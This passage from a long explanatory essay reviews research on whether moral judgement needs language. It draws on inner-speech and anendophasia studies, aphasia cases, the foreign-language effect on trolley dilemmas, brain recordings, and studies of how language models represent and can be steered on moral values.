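| Comparing silhouettes | 95.6% | 95.5% | No |

The effects on memory and rhyme were fairly small. A person who scored one standard deviation higher for inner speech recalled about 0.17 standard deviations more words. Each extra point on the questionnaire multiplied the odds of a correct rhyme judgement by about 1.4. People with less inner speech were not reliably slower at judging rhymes. Those among them who said the words aloud did about as well on both tasks as people with more inner speech, so speaking aloud seems to have compensated for having less inner speech.

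The switching result is the most relevant to following norms. Interference experiments suggest that adults use inner speech to remember which rule applies, yet people who report little inner speech switched between rules about as well as people who report more. They have probably found other ways to keep track. However, the study could reliably detect only medium or large differences (about 0.6 standard deviations or more), and its task of adding 3 to a number didn't tempt people to break a rule.

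### Does anyone have no inner speech at all?

Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech. In *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, Lind (2025) accepts that their results are a real contribution but finds no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech completely. Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that many people in their low-scoring group reported some inner speech, and they recommend screening a larger group to find people who report none.

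Nedergaard and Lupyan argue for believing people who report no inner voice because the reports are consistent and correlate with differences in performance. This is a good reason to think that the questionnaire measures something real. But low scorers may produce less inner speech or just notice less of it, and Nedergaard and Lupyan say that their measurements cannot separate the two.

The lists of similar-sounding words give some reason to suspect that low scorers use more inner speech than they notice. Such lists are hard to remember partly because people repeat the words silently and confuse the sounds, so people without inner speech should have less trouble with them. Low scorers recalled 0.67 fewer words from these lists than from lists of unrelated words, and high scorers recalled 0.76 fewer. The difference between the groups was not reliable, but the study had less power to detect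 an effect of this kind, so the low scorers may have been somewhat less affected.

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt thinks researchers should settle the matter by sampling people's experience more carefully. In his method, descriptive experience sampling, a beeper goes off at unpredictable times and people note what was in their mind just before it. An interviewer later helps them separate what they experienced from what they assume they must have experienced. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* (Alexander, Hedrick and Stark, 2024) describes a study in which young adults did this six times a day for three days. On average, 26% of the samples included inner speech, but individuals ranged from 0% to 75%.

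Hurlburt (2026), in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, argues that Nedergaard and Lupyan tested a questionnaire score but drew conclusions about an experience. He still thinks that people with no inner speech, or almost none, exist and are probably common, though he says it may be impossible in practice to tell the two groups apart. Arithmetic supports this last point, since someone who has inner speech 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of having none at any of 18 beeps.

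Whether a person has no inner speech or almost none makes little difference to the question of whether moral thought depends on it. Someone who uses inner speech for a few minutes a day but makes moral judgements all day must make most of them without it. A bigger concern is that people may have a lot of inner speech that they fail to notice, and careful interviews are the best available check on that.

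Alain Morin, a psychologist who studies inner speech, has a different reason for doubt. In Mount Royal University's *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?*, he argues that people without inner speech would be expected to have poor judgement, planning and self-control, and suggests that those who report none may fail to notice their inner speech or misinterpret it. But his argument assumes that judgement and self-control need inner speech, and studying people who report none could help researchers test that assumption.

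### Thoughts without words or pictures

Hurlburt's method also bears on Bermúdez's claim that people can examine their own thoughts only in sentences. In about 22% of samples, people report a definite thought with no words, images or other symbols. Nedergaard and Lupyan give the example of a woman wondering whether her friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck. She was conscious of the question, and it contained an "or", which is hard to show in a picture.

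If her report is accurate, a conscious thought can have some logical structure without a sentence. Bermúdez could reply that she experienced the question as a single whole, and that examining a thought requires being aware of its parts. She might also have used words without noticing them. Her example still counts against the view that a person must hear a sentence in their head to wonder whether to keep a promise.

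### Conscience and self-control without a reported inner voice

Nobody seems to have tested moral judgement, guilt or self-control in people who report no inner voice. *A Systematic Review of Relationships Between Self-Directed Speech and Self-Processes* (2026) covers research from 2000 to 2025 on topics such as self-consciousness, rumination and self-esteem, but does not list guilt or moral judgement.

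In the nearest study, *When you are talking to yourself, is anybody listening?*, Verhaeghen and Mirabito (2021) asked 433 adults what they use inner speech for and compared the answers with measures of wisdom, self-compassion and moral values. People who used inner speech to direct their memory and attention put more weight on values that protect individuals, such as care and fairness. Those who used it to evaluate and motivate themselves put more weight on values that hold groups together, such as loyalty and respect for authority. Most other uses of inner speech had no beneficial link with these measures. Verhaeghen and Mirabito concluded that in adults, inner speech mostly accompanies self-regulation without contributing to it.

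Morin objected that this contradicted earlier research and that the surveys were inadequate. In their reply, *The curious incident of inner speech in self-regulation*, Verhaeghen and Mirabito (2022) accept that inner speech can affect self-control in some circumstances, including during childhood. But they say there is no evidence that adults' habitual inner speech does so, and they propose a joint study with Morin. Neither side's evidence bears much on moral judgement. The survey measured which values people hold, not how they judge an accident or a lie, and did not single out people with no inner voice.

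Ordinary life provides some indirect evidence. If people with little inner speech were often callous or unable to restrain themselves, their families and doctors would probably have noticed long before psychologists named the condition. Cleveland Clinic's *Anendophasia* describes the lack of an inner voice as a thinking style that usually needs no treatment, unless it interferes with daily tasks or begins suddenly after a head injury or stroke. Zoé Schelp, who surveyed 344 people with differing inner voices, likewise calls it a difference rather than a deficit in the University of Auckland's *Uncovering the secrets of the ‘silent mind’* (2026).

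This counts against a large effect on moral judgement or norm compliance, but a modest one could easily go unnoticed. In Nedergaard and Lupyan's study, people with more inner speech were much more likely to go back over past conversations and rehearse future ones. Someone who replays a quarrel may realise they were unfair and work out how to apologise. Someone who doesn't replay it might reach the same conclusion by picturing the other person's face or talking to a friend, or might not reach it at all.

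A researcher could test this by asking people to describe a recent quarrel and then, a week later, asking whether they had changed their minds about who was at fault. A questionnaire Nedergaard and Lupyan used already includes an item on using inner speech to consider whether one's actions were right. But a low score would mean only that a person doesn't do this in words, not that they feel less guilt.

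People who report no inner voice still have all their language, as did the adults in the interference experiments. Their lives are therefore evidence about whether moral thought needs an inner voice, but not about whether it needs language.

### Inner speech when outer speech is gone

Sierpowska and colleagues (2020), in *The black box of global aphasia*, studied a woman who developed global aphasia after surgeons removed a brain tumour. Blood had collected over the middle part of her left frontal lobe. She had severe difficulty speaking, understanding and repeating words, but could do nonverbal tasks and tasks that required her to analyse concepts. The aphasia resolved about a month after the operation. She then said she had been able to put her thoughts into words internally during the aphasia, even though the sounds came out wrong when she tried to speak.

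Like Brother John, she described the episode after her language had returned, and she may have remembered wordless thoughts as if they had been in words. But Brother John said his inner speech failed as badly as his outer speech, so a general tendency to add words in hindsight can't easily explain both accounts.

Other people with aphasia report losing their inner speech. An article in Nautilus describes a woman with global aphasia whose inner monologue vanished for months. The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, whose case Alexander and colleagues mention, lost nearly all her inner speech after a left-hemisphere stroke and wrote of "the dramatic silence that had taken residency inside my head". She said the silence affected her sense of who she was. People with the same diagnosis may therefore differ in whether they can think in words.

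### Judging rhymes in silence

Researchers usually test inner speech in aphasia by asking people to judge rhymes silently. In *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues (2015) showed 11 people with aphasia and 12 healthy people pairs of pictures on a touchscreen. Participants touched a tick if the pictures' names rhymed, a cross if the names didn't rhyme, or a question mark if they didn't know. Half of the rhyming pairs had different spellings, such as "box" and "socks", so that participants couldn't find the answer by picturing the written words.

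When judging rhymes silently, the people with aphasia got 54% right, little better than guessing, whereas the healthy people got 91%. But when the examiner said pairs of words aloud, the people with aphasia judged 87% correctly, so most of them could still recognise a rhyme. One woman named objects well (51 out of 60) and got nine of ten spoken rhymes right, but only 17 of 40 silent ones.

These people appear to have lost more of their inner speech than their outer speech, but the silent task also requires them to hold two names in mind and compare them, and sometimes to try several names for the same picture. Someone who first thinks of "package" has to replace it with "box" to find the rhyme. Tests of attention and executive function did not predict the silent scores, but a relationship would have been hard to detect with only 11 people, nearly all of whom scored close to chance.

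An earlier study by Geva and colleagues used written words, so participants didn't have to find the names themselves. Those with aphasia got about 80% right. Some did well silently but poorly aloud, and others did the reverse. The first pattern is the important one for research on thought because it suggests that a person's inner speech can be better than their speech aloud.

Failing at silent rhymes also differs from having no inner voice in Nedergaard and Lupyan's sense. Their participants who scored low on inner speech judged most rhymes correctly, so people who seldom talk to themselves can apparently still call up the sound of a name when a task requires it.

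### Asking people with aphasia what they experience

Alexander and colleagues used a simpler form of experience sampling with 23 adults who had had strokes. They first spent a long session explaining, with pictures and examples, what counts as inner speech. Feeling sad does not count, nor does picturing an object without its name. The participants then received text messages twice a day, five days a week, for three weeks, asking whether they had been having inner speech when the message arrived.

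When asked, the participants with aphasia reported using inner speech 78% of the time on average, most often to remember, plan and motivate themselves. One man reported it only about a fifth of the time, while several people reported it every time. The severity of their aphasia did not predict how often they reported inner speech.

None of the 23 participants had severe aphasia, so these figures don't show that people with severe aphasia have inner speech. Twelve had mild aphasia, four had moderate aphasia, and seven scored in a range that the test labels latent or no aphasia. The contrast with the 26% in Hurlburt's young adults also doesn't show that strokes increase inner speech. Unlike Hurlburt, Alexander and colleagues did not interview people after each day of sampling, and a message that asks about inner speech may prompt some.

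Brain recordings might eventually let researchers check for inner speech without relying on anyone's report. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes implants that picked up the content of sentences people said only in their heads. That research did not concern aphasia, and a stroke that causes aphasia may damage the areas the implants record from.

### Testing a patient who cannot speak

People can lose the ability to speak for reasons other than aphasia, and many of them still think in words. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) studied people who communicate through speech-generating devices, and almost all of them described an inner voice unlike the one their device produces. One man, whose device speaks Mexican Spanish, said his inner voice is Argentine.

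A patient's silence is not evidence that they think without words. Suppose a man with severe aphasia watches a silent film and correctly points to the character who knocked over a shelf on purpose. If he can still say to himself "she meant to do it", his success shows only that moral judgement doesn't require speaking aloud. This is why researchers studying language and thought recruit people with severe impairments across all forms of language, and why Baldo and colleagues object that patients such as SA may still have some inner speech.

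Testing comprehension as well as speech helps, but Sierpowska's patient reported that she had formed thoughts in words while she had severe trouble understanding others. If her memory was accurate, poor comprehension, like poor speech, doesn't rule out inner speech. A study of moral judgement would therefore need to measure both comprehension and inner speech.

The rhyme test is difficult to give to such patients because they may not understand what a rhyme is. Researchers could teach it by demonstration, as with card sorting, along with a second game in which the patient pairs objects by colour. A patient who learned the colour game but never the rhyming one would probably be unable to call up the sounds of names. The patient might still have inner speech too brief or faint to compare. But if the same patient could tell deliberate harm from accidents, it would be hard to argue that they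 relied on silent sentences to do it.

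## Moral problems read in a foreign language, and what brain recordings add

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, found that people were more willing to push one man off a footbridge to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language than in their native one. Later work suggests that the effect is much smaller than first reported and appears mainly when somebody has to harm the victim directly. These studies tested judgements of sacrificial dilemmas, so they provide little evidence about how people justify or revise their moral judgements.

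### Pushing the man in a second language

In the first experiment, 317 people read the footbridge dilemma with a cartoon of the scene. Half read it in their native language and half in a language they had begun learning at an average age of 14. In the second experiment, 725 native speakers of Spanish or English read it without a cartoon. They also read the switch dilemma, in which diverting the trolley kills one man instead of five.

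| Dilemma | Would sacrifice one, native language | Would sacrifice one, foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, first experiment | 20% | 33% |
| Footbridge, second experiment | 18% | 44% |
| Switch, second experiment | 81% | 80% |

In the second experiment, both Spanish speakers using English and English speakers using Spanish were readier to push the man. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from the culture a language brings to mind, such as one that puts the group first in the case of Spanish. It is also unlikely that people were just guessing more in a foreign language. Guessing could raise acceptance of pushing from 18% to 44% only if about four in five people answered at random, and that much guessing would have cut acceptance in the switch dilemma from 81% to about 56%.

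### How large is the effect?

*Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022) pooled 91 experiments with 13,886 participants. Using a foreign language multiplied the odds of the utilitarian or "unbiased" choice by 1.34. With that odds ratio, if 20% of people would push the man in their native language, about 25% would in a foreign one. The odds ratio in Costa and colleagues' second experiment was about 3.6, but a fifth of the pooled experiments concerned risky choices rather than moral ones, and many of the rest used dilemmas like the switch.

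Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, looked only at moral problems and separated them by type. Across 9,672 people, the effect was 0.32 standard deviations for personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, which would raise the share of people willing to sacrifice one person to save others from 20% to roughly 31%. They found no reliable effect overall for impersonal dilemmas or everyday moral cases. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, also found the effect in personal dilemmas, but it was weaker in people who said they read the foreign language well. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on such dilemmas, calls even the effect in personal dilemmas very small. A rise of five to eleven percentage points on the footbridge is a reasonable estimate, though it could be too high if studies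 that found no effect went unpublished.

The results also vary a great deal. Del Maschio and colleagues expect 95% of similar future studies to find odds ratios between 0.29 and 6.11. On a logarithmic scale, which treats effects in both directions equally, about a third of those studies would find the opposite effect. Del Maschio and colleagues infer that the great majority should find the effect, because most of the range lies above 1. This is too optimistic, because odds ratios for the opposite effect can only fall between 0 and 1.

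*The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) found no effect of language on choices. The study gave 24 dilemmas to 150 native English speakers who also knew Spanish. The odds ratio for language was 0.98, with a margin of error from 0.70 to 1.38. A second study of 121 people, using other dilemmas, found no effect on moral inclinations either. Hu and colleagues suspect publication bias in the earlier research. Del Maschio and colleagues tested for it and did not detect any, but they had included only published articles.

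Hu and colleagues' participants were also quite fluent. They had started learning Spanish at about age seven on average and rated their ability at about 5.5 out of 7. *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, a review of 57 studies, concludes that the effect in personal dilemmas is consistent at intermediate proficiency but inconsistent at high proficiency. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no effect in 52 students who had learned both Catalan and Spanish early. The null results are therefore stronger evidence against an effect in fluent bilinguals than in less proficient speakers.

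### Weaker emotion

Costa and colleagues think that people find the push less upsetting in a foreign language. Emotional phrases produce weaker skin responses in a foreign language than in a native one. This explanation also fits the difference between the two dilemmas, since pulling a switch upsets people less to begin with.

Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, measured both emotion and judgement to test whether weaker emotion explains why people judge some moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language. The foreign language dulled people's emotions in both dilemmas but changed their judgements only in the footbridge one, and the drop in emotion did not statistically account for the change.

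Many Italians learn Venetian, a regional language, at home in early childhood, and earlier research found that it stirs emotion about as strongly as Italian does. Yet the same research found that people were readier to push the man in Venetian than in Italian, and *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues, 2024) found that Venetian and English weakened rule-based judgement to a similar degree. Weaker emotion may still contribute when the language is foreign, but something else must explain the effect of Venetian.

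### More deliberation

Reading a foreign language is slow, so it might make people think harder about costs and benefits. If so, they should give more weight to outcomes, not just less weight to rules. A single answer to the footbridge dilemma can't distinguish these possibilities, so Peressotti and colleagues gave 608 people pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a police officer can torture a bomber to find the remaining bombs, which will injure people in one version and only spray paint in the other. Someone who goes by outcomes may accept torture only in the first version, while someone who follows a rule against torture rejects it in both.

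The method assumes that people go by outcomes with probability U and, when they don't, reject the harm on principle with probability D. The researchers calculate these as follows:

- U is the share of low-benefit harms a person rejects, minus the share of high-benefit harms they reject.
- D is the share of high-benefit harms they reject, divided by (1 − U).

On average, people rejected about 84% of the low-benefit harms and 51% of the high-benefit ones. That gives a U of 0.33 and a D of 0.51 ÷ 0.67, or 0.76.

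| Group | D in Italian | D in the other language | U in Italian | U in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian–English | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Italian–Venetian | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

D fell reliably, but the small drop in U could be due to chance. If people were deliberating more about outcomes, U should have risen, and it did not. Peressotti and colleagues set out to repeat six earlier foreign-language experiments, all of which had also found a lower D and no rise in U.

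People's yes-or-no answers to the high-benefit dilemmas did not reliably change, but such a change would be hard to detect. Because U was slightly lower as well, the formula and the averages imply that people rejected the harm only one or two percentage points less often.

Bialek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025), in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, use invented numbers to explain why weakening both tendencies would change people's choices more in the footbridge dilemma than in the switch dilemma. On the footbridge, the rule against harm has a strength of 10 and the wish to save more lives a strength of 8. If a foreign language weakens both by a quarter, to 7.5 and 6, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.5 and a few more people accept the sacrifice. In the switch dilemma, both might start at 8 and fall to 6, so people's choices would stay the same.

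Their own experiment supports only part of this. They asked 103 Tanzanians to rate the morality of a man whose actions saved five people from a wildebeest stampede but killed another. Ratings were about 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale in Swahili than in Chagga, the participants' native language. The model predicts a larger difference when the man harmed the victim more directly, but the experiment did not reliably show this. It may have been too small to detect the effect.

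Hu and colleagues' results also count against the deliberation account. In their first study, people gave a quick answer, said how right it felt, and then reread the dilemma and reconsidered. In Spanish they felt less sure, spent 16.6 seconds reconsidering instead of 9.0, and had about twice the odds of changing their minds, but their final answers were no more utilitarian. Some of the extra time was probably due to slower reading, but the reversals suggest that people did rethink. In the second study, participants again took longer but did not reverse their decisions more often.

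### Weaker access to norms

Geipel and colleagues suggest that a foreign language makes moral and social norms harder to recall. People learn many norms as children, through scoldings, stories and explanations in their native language, and memories can be linked to the language in which they were formed. In further scenarios, the researchers found that a foreign language affected judgement when the proposed action broke a social or moral norm.

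Peressotti and colleagues favour a similar explanation but place the learning in the schools, churches and public institutions that help form Italians' moral views. Italians rarely use either Venetian or English there, which would explain why an intimate family language has the same effect as one learned from textbooks.

The Tanzanian result doesn't fit that version well. Swahili is the country's official language, while schools don't teach Chagga. If public life tied norms to a language, people should have been stricter about the sacrifice in Swahili, but they were more lenient. The result fits better with the idea that the norms were learned at home, though that idea doesn't explain the Venetian result well. The two experiments measured different things, so one account might still explain both. Researchers could test the accounts more directly by asking the same bilinguals which norms they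 learned at home and which at school, then presenting violations of each in both languages.

### Poorer comprehension

The simplest explanation is that people don't fully understand the foreign text. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by screening participants. Costa and colleagues excluded 41 people from their first experiment because they didn't understand the scenario, and Hu and colleagues used quizzes before and after the dilemmas. In Costa and colleagues' second experiment, some participants also tried three logic puzzles. At least one was solved by 60% of those using the foreign language, compared with 47% of those using their native language, so the foreign-language group can't have been badly confused.

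These checks would catch a reader who thought the trolley was going to stop, but not one who followed the facts and gave little thought to the people involved. *Reduced engagement of Theory of Mind regions during lower-proficiency language comprehension* (Malik-Moraleda, Vemuri and Fedorenko, 2026) provides a first sign that this may happen. Twenty-five multilingual people had their brains scanned as they heard passages from *Alice in Wonderland* in their dominant language and in one they knew less well. Brain areas used to think about other minds responded less in the weaker language (a signal change of 0.11%, against 0.31% in the dominant language). In the temporo-parietal junction on both sides, the response fell from 0.75% to 0.20%, which was not reliably above baseline.

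If the same thing happens with the footbridge dilemma, readers may think less about the man's plans and fears, and so find it easier to push him. Amit and Greene's participants pictured the single victim especially vividly in that dilemma, which could explain why the language matters less in the switch dilemma.

This is a conference abstract about a small group who did no moral task. Among the 18 people whose comprehension the researchers measured, those who understood the story better had stronger responses, so people with weaker responses may simply have missed parts of it. A better test would use stories like the one about Grace and the powder. If readers think less about other minds in a foreign language, they should judge Grace more by what happened and less by what she believed.

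### What happens once the sentence is understood

Brain recordings can also help show which areas contribute to moral judgement after a person has understood the words. UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* describes a study in which 64 people had their brains scanned while rating short descriptions of moral violations, such as cheating on a test, and of merely odd behaviour, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. Moral violations engaged the medial prefrontal cortex, the temporo-parietal junction and the posterior cingulate, among other areas, more than odd behaviour did. These areas overlapped strikingly with those used for theory of mind.

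A computer program could also tell from the finer pattern of brain activity whether a person was judging, for example, unfairness or betrayal. The researchers take this as evidence that the brain handles different moral issues differently, though some of the pattern may reflect the subject matter of the sentences. The comparison cannot show that people could make moral judgements without their language areas, because those areas would be active while they read either kind of description. It does suggest that much of the additional processing in moral judgement happens outside those areas, as scans of people doing logic suggest for deduction.

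Scans are too slow to show when this work begins. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 33 people as they read about a driver called Rose. The second sentence always said that she sped up the car, but the first sentence varied:

- Children had started crossing the road in front of her, which made speeding up immoral.
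- Her car had no gas, which made speeding up implausible.
- She was late for work, which made speeding up unremarkable.

The immoral version produced a positive voltage starting about 300 milliseconds after the words "sped up", and the implausible version produced one later. Ratings of how moral the act was helped predict the size of the later part of this response even after the researchers accounted for plausibility, but plausibility ratings did not help once they accounted for morality. The participants were reading for comprehension, and nobody asked them to judge the act during the recording. Three hundred milliseconds is also too short for most people to say an objection silently to themselves.

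But the brain response may have reflected emotion rather than moral judgement, since people also tended to react more emotionally to the acts they rated as less moral. Similar voltages follow grammatical errors and irony, so the response isn't specific to moral thought. The two responses seemed to appear in different places on the scalp, but this difference was not statistically reliable, and Meng and colleagues call their findings tentative.

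Other scans show activity in the left hemisphere, where most people's language network lies. In *Neural correlates of moral judgments in first- and third-person perspectives*, judging moral statements in the first person engaged the left temporo-parietal junction more than a non-moral task did. *Moral judgment modulation by disgust priming via altered fronto-temporal functional connectivity* reports more activity during moral choices than during non-moral ones in the left middle temporal and left angular gyri, among many other areas. These areas lie in or close to the language network, so the findings could mean that people put moral problems into words as they judge them.

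The location alone is weak evidence that the left-sided activity comes from language. The left temporo-parietal junction also matters for understanding beliefs, as patients with damage there showed on the false-belief videos. In *Neural Correlates of Moral Evaluation and Psychopathic Traits*, 122 young men judged pictures, and immoral scenes produced strong responses on both sides of the brain. To test whether language explains the left-sided activity, researchers would have to locate each person's language network first, as Kean and colleagues did for logic, and then show the same immoral acts in words and in pictures.

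### A route to judgement or its medium?

Language could affect moral judgement because the problem is presented in words, or because people use words to judge it. The foreign-language effect is better evidence for the first possibility. A description in a language the reader knows less well may convey less of the victim's fear, as a blurred photograph might, even if the reader then judges the scene without using words.

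If weaker access to norms explains the effect, language does somewhat more than convey the problem, because native words would also help a person remember a rule against killing. But a word could call up a rule that the person doesn't store as a sentence, just as a smell can bring back the sight of a childhood kitchen. Someone with severe aphasia might then lose words as a reminder of the rule but still recall it on seeing the man at the edge of the bridge.

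The effect is also compatible with people making moral judgments in words, since someone who thinks through the dilemma in halting Spanish might have trouble forming an objection. But participants could also have switched silently to their native language, and none of these experiments recorded which language they were thinking in.

In Costa and colleagues' two experiments, the effect was 13 percentage points when a cartoon accompanied the text and 26 when there was only text, as one would expect if the picture supplied some of what the foreign words failed to convey. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in their participants and languages. A better test would be to show bilinguals a silent film of the push and then ask them one short question in either language. If the effect disappeared, it must have come from the description. If it remained, the language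 in which people think about the question would probably matter too.

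## How language models represent values

SA and GS lost most of their language but could still find hidden rules. Language models are close to the opposite case, because these AI systems learn almost everything from text. They are first trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then trained further in how to behave. If so much human reasoning survives without language, it is puzzling that a system trained mostly on text can answer a moral question sensibly.

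Part of the explanation is that people write down much of what they know. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) points out that language can convey common sense and scientific knowledge, so a model can learn both from language even if people don't think in language. Thousands of complaints about queue-jumpers, for example, contain a lot of information about fairness.

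A model could store that information in at least two ways. It might hold patterns of words, such as the tendency of "cheated" to appear near "wrong". Or it might form a more abstract concept of unfairness that words express. These possibilities predict different results when researchers change the question or the model.

| Change | If values are patterns of words | If values are abstract concepts |
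|---|---|---|
| Translate or rephrase a dilemma | Answers often change | Answers mostly stay the same |
| Change an important fact but few of the words | Answers may stay the same | Answers change if the fact matters morally |
| Strengthen a value that researchers located using one language | Answers change mainly in that language | Answers change in other languages too |
| Leave the word "morally" out of the question | Other parts of the model produce the answer | The same parts produce it |

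### How training shapes a model's values

In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model will predict the rest of "He was ashamed that he had laughed at" better if its parameters reflect what people are usually ashamed of, so it can learn this without anyone labeling cruelty as wrong.

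Developers then fine-tune the model. They may train it on examples of good answers, or have people compare answers and reward the kind they prefer. This training seems to alter values the model already has. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven models before and after fine-tuning, looking for five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

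In all seven pretrained models, internal activity differed between each of the five moral concerns and ordinary social norms, though some differences were slight. Fine-tuning increased the difference for care in one Llama model and reduced all five differences in a Qwen model.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also tries to teach values through written reasons. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules" and tries to explain any rules it does contain. The company wants Claude to understand the relevant considerations well enough to construct the rules itself and to act well in cases the rules don't cover. The constitution's predecessor was a simpler list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, according to a Fortune article by Nolan (2026).

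Some evidence suggests that language models behave better when they are taught the reasons for good behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic report that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others was among their most effective methods. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs also improved its behaviour, even in tests that looked nothing like them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

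These results count against the crudest version of the word-pattern view, because a story about an honest robot shares few phrases with a test of an AI agent at work. They don't show how the model stores what it learned. A model could learn a value from sentences but store it in some other form, just as adults can calculate without the number words they used when learning arithmetic.

### Language and thought in models

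In a paper first circulated in 2023, Mahowald and colleagues used the evidence from aphasia to warn against confusing fluency with thought. They distinguish formal from functional competence. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge and an understanding of other people. They concluded that the language models of the time had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence.

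Mahowald and colleagues' distinction is still useful, but their conclusion is out of date. By late 2026, the best models solve open problems in mathematics and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day. This doesn't refute everything in the paper, because it doubted that text prediction alone would be enough, and developers have since added a lot of other training.

Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, object to using aphasia as evidence that language and thought are separate, because even if adults use separate brain systems for them, the two may not have developed separately. The objection is strong for models, which acquire both from the same text.

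Language models are also difficult to test. Researchers can ask a person with aphasia to compose music or solve a puzzle without words, but van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models* that this is impossible with a text-only model. One of their examples is the unexpected contents test. SA took it with a real pillbox, but a text-only model receives a description of the box and might find the answer from relations between the words. Rewriting the story helps to rule out memorised answers, but the new version still consists of words.

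Many current models accept images, so researchers could show them a silent scene. That would remove words from the problem but not from the model's training. A better approach is to switch off chosen parts of the model, see what changes, and switch them on again, which nobody could do to a patient.

In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026), some of the same neuroscientists now propose that the brain's language network provides only a shallow understanding, based on how people use words. For deeper understanding, they suggest, the brain has to send information to other areas, which build models of minds, objects and places. The clearest evidence is that reading about other people's beliefs engages the right temporo-parietal junction.

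Casto and colleagues treat early models such as GPT-2 as the clearest examples of shallow understanding. But they also cite work in which models trained only on text developed separate specialisations for language and for other kinds of thinking. A model might therefore process a moral problem partly outside the components it uses for grammar, even though it learned about both from text. Casto and colleagues don't discuss moral judgement in models, so this has to be tested by examining the models' internal processing.

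### Finding and changing a concept

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. Yu and colleagues did this by averaging the lists for one set of texts, such as scenes about care, and subtracting the average for a comparison set.

A real list contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the lists for the scenes about care average (6, 5) and those for the comparison scenes average (3, 1).

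1. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5.
2. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8).
3. If a new text produces (2, 1), its score for care is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
4. Adding five times the direction changes the activity to (5, 5) and raises the score to 7.

The third step only detects the concept, and a model might contain information about care without using it. The fourth step, called steering, tests whether the direction affects what the model does.

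Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along directions for the five moral concerns and gave them a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, support for the value rose and fell steadily with the strength of activity along its direction. Steering also affected answers about political ideology and other values.

This is good evidence that the directions influence models' statements about values. It is weaker evidence about how the models would behave, because statements and behavior can differ, as when a person endorses loyalty on a questionnaire and then betrays a friend.

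### Do different languages share the same concepts?

The best-known evidence that language models share concepts between languages concerns antonyms, not morality. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active in each language. They triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in this model as in a smaller one.

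The researchers also asked Claude to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal concept of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. But their method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and "large" is a much simpler concept than "unfair".

In a similar study, *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote dilemmas about 12 Chinese social values, including integrity, patriotism and the rule of law, and translated them into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. Each dilemma offered one action that upheld the value and one that sacrificed it. The researchers used the Chinese versions to find a direction for each value, then steered the models along it. Steering also increased their support for the value in the other five languages.

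That is hard to explain if the models stored only patterns of Chinese words. But the direction may not represent the value the researchers intended. The rejected action always put short-term or personal gain first, so a direction for "integrity" might partly represent unselfishness, or just the answer that sounds more respectable.

The models' answers also differed between languages despite the shared direction. Before steering, Mistral-7B had an average support score of 64 in Chinese and 91 in Russian. Both languages may share the concept, but text in one may activate it more strongly.

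### Moral concepts or general evaluation?

An abstract concept may not be specifically moral. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found directions for six moral concerns in small pretrained models and measured how similar those directions were. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the moral directions averaged 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the moral directions were distinct but had something in common.

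The common part could be moral, or it could be the emotional force that cruelty, betrayal and unfairness all have. The study also found each direction from only 32 pairs of sentences. Its results on dilemmas are still suggestive. When a nurse breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain, care conflicts with authority. The directions for such dilemmas partly combined the directions for the two concerns involved, but most of each was specific to the conflict.

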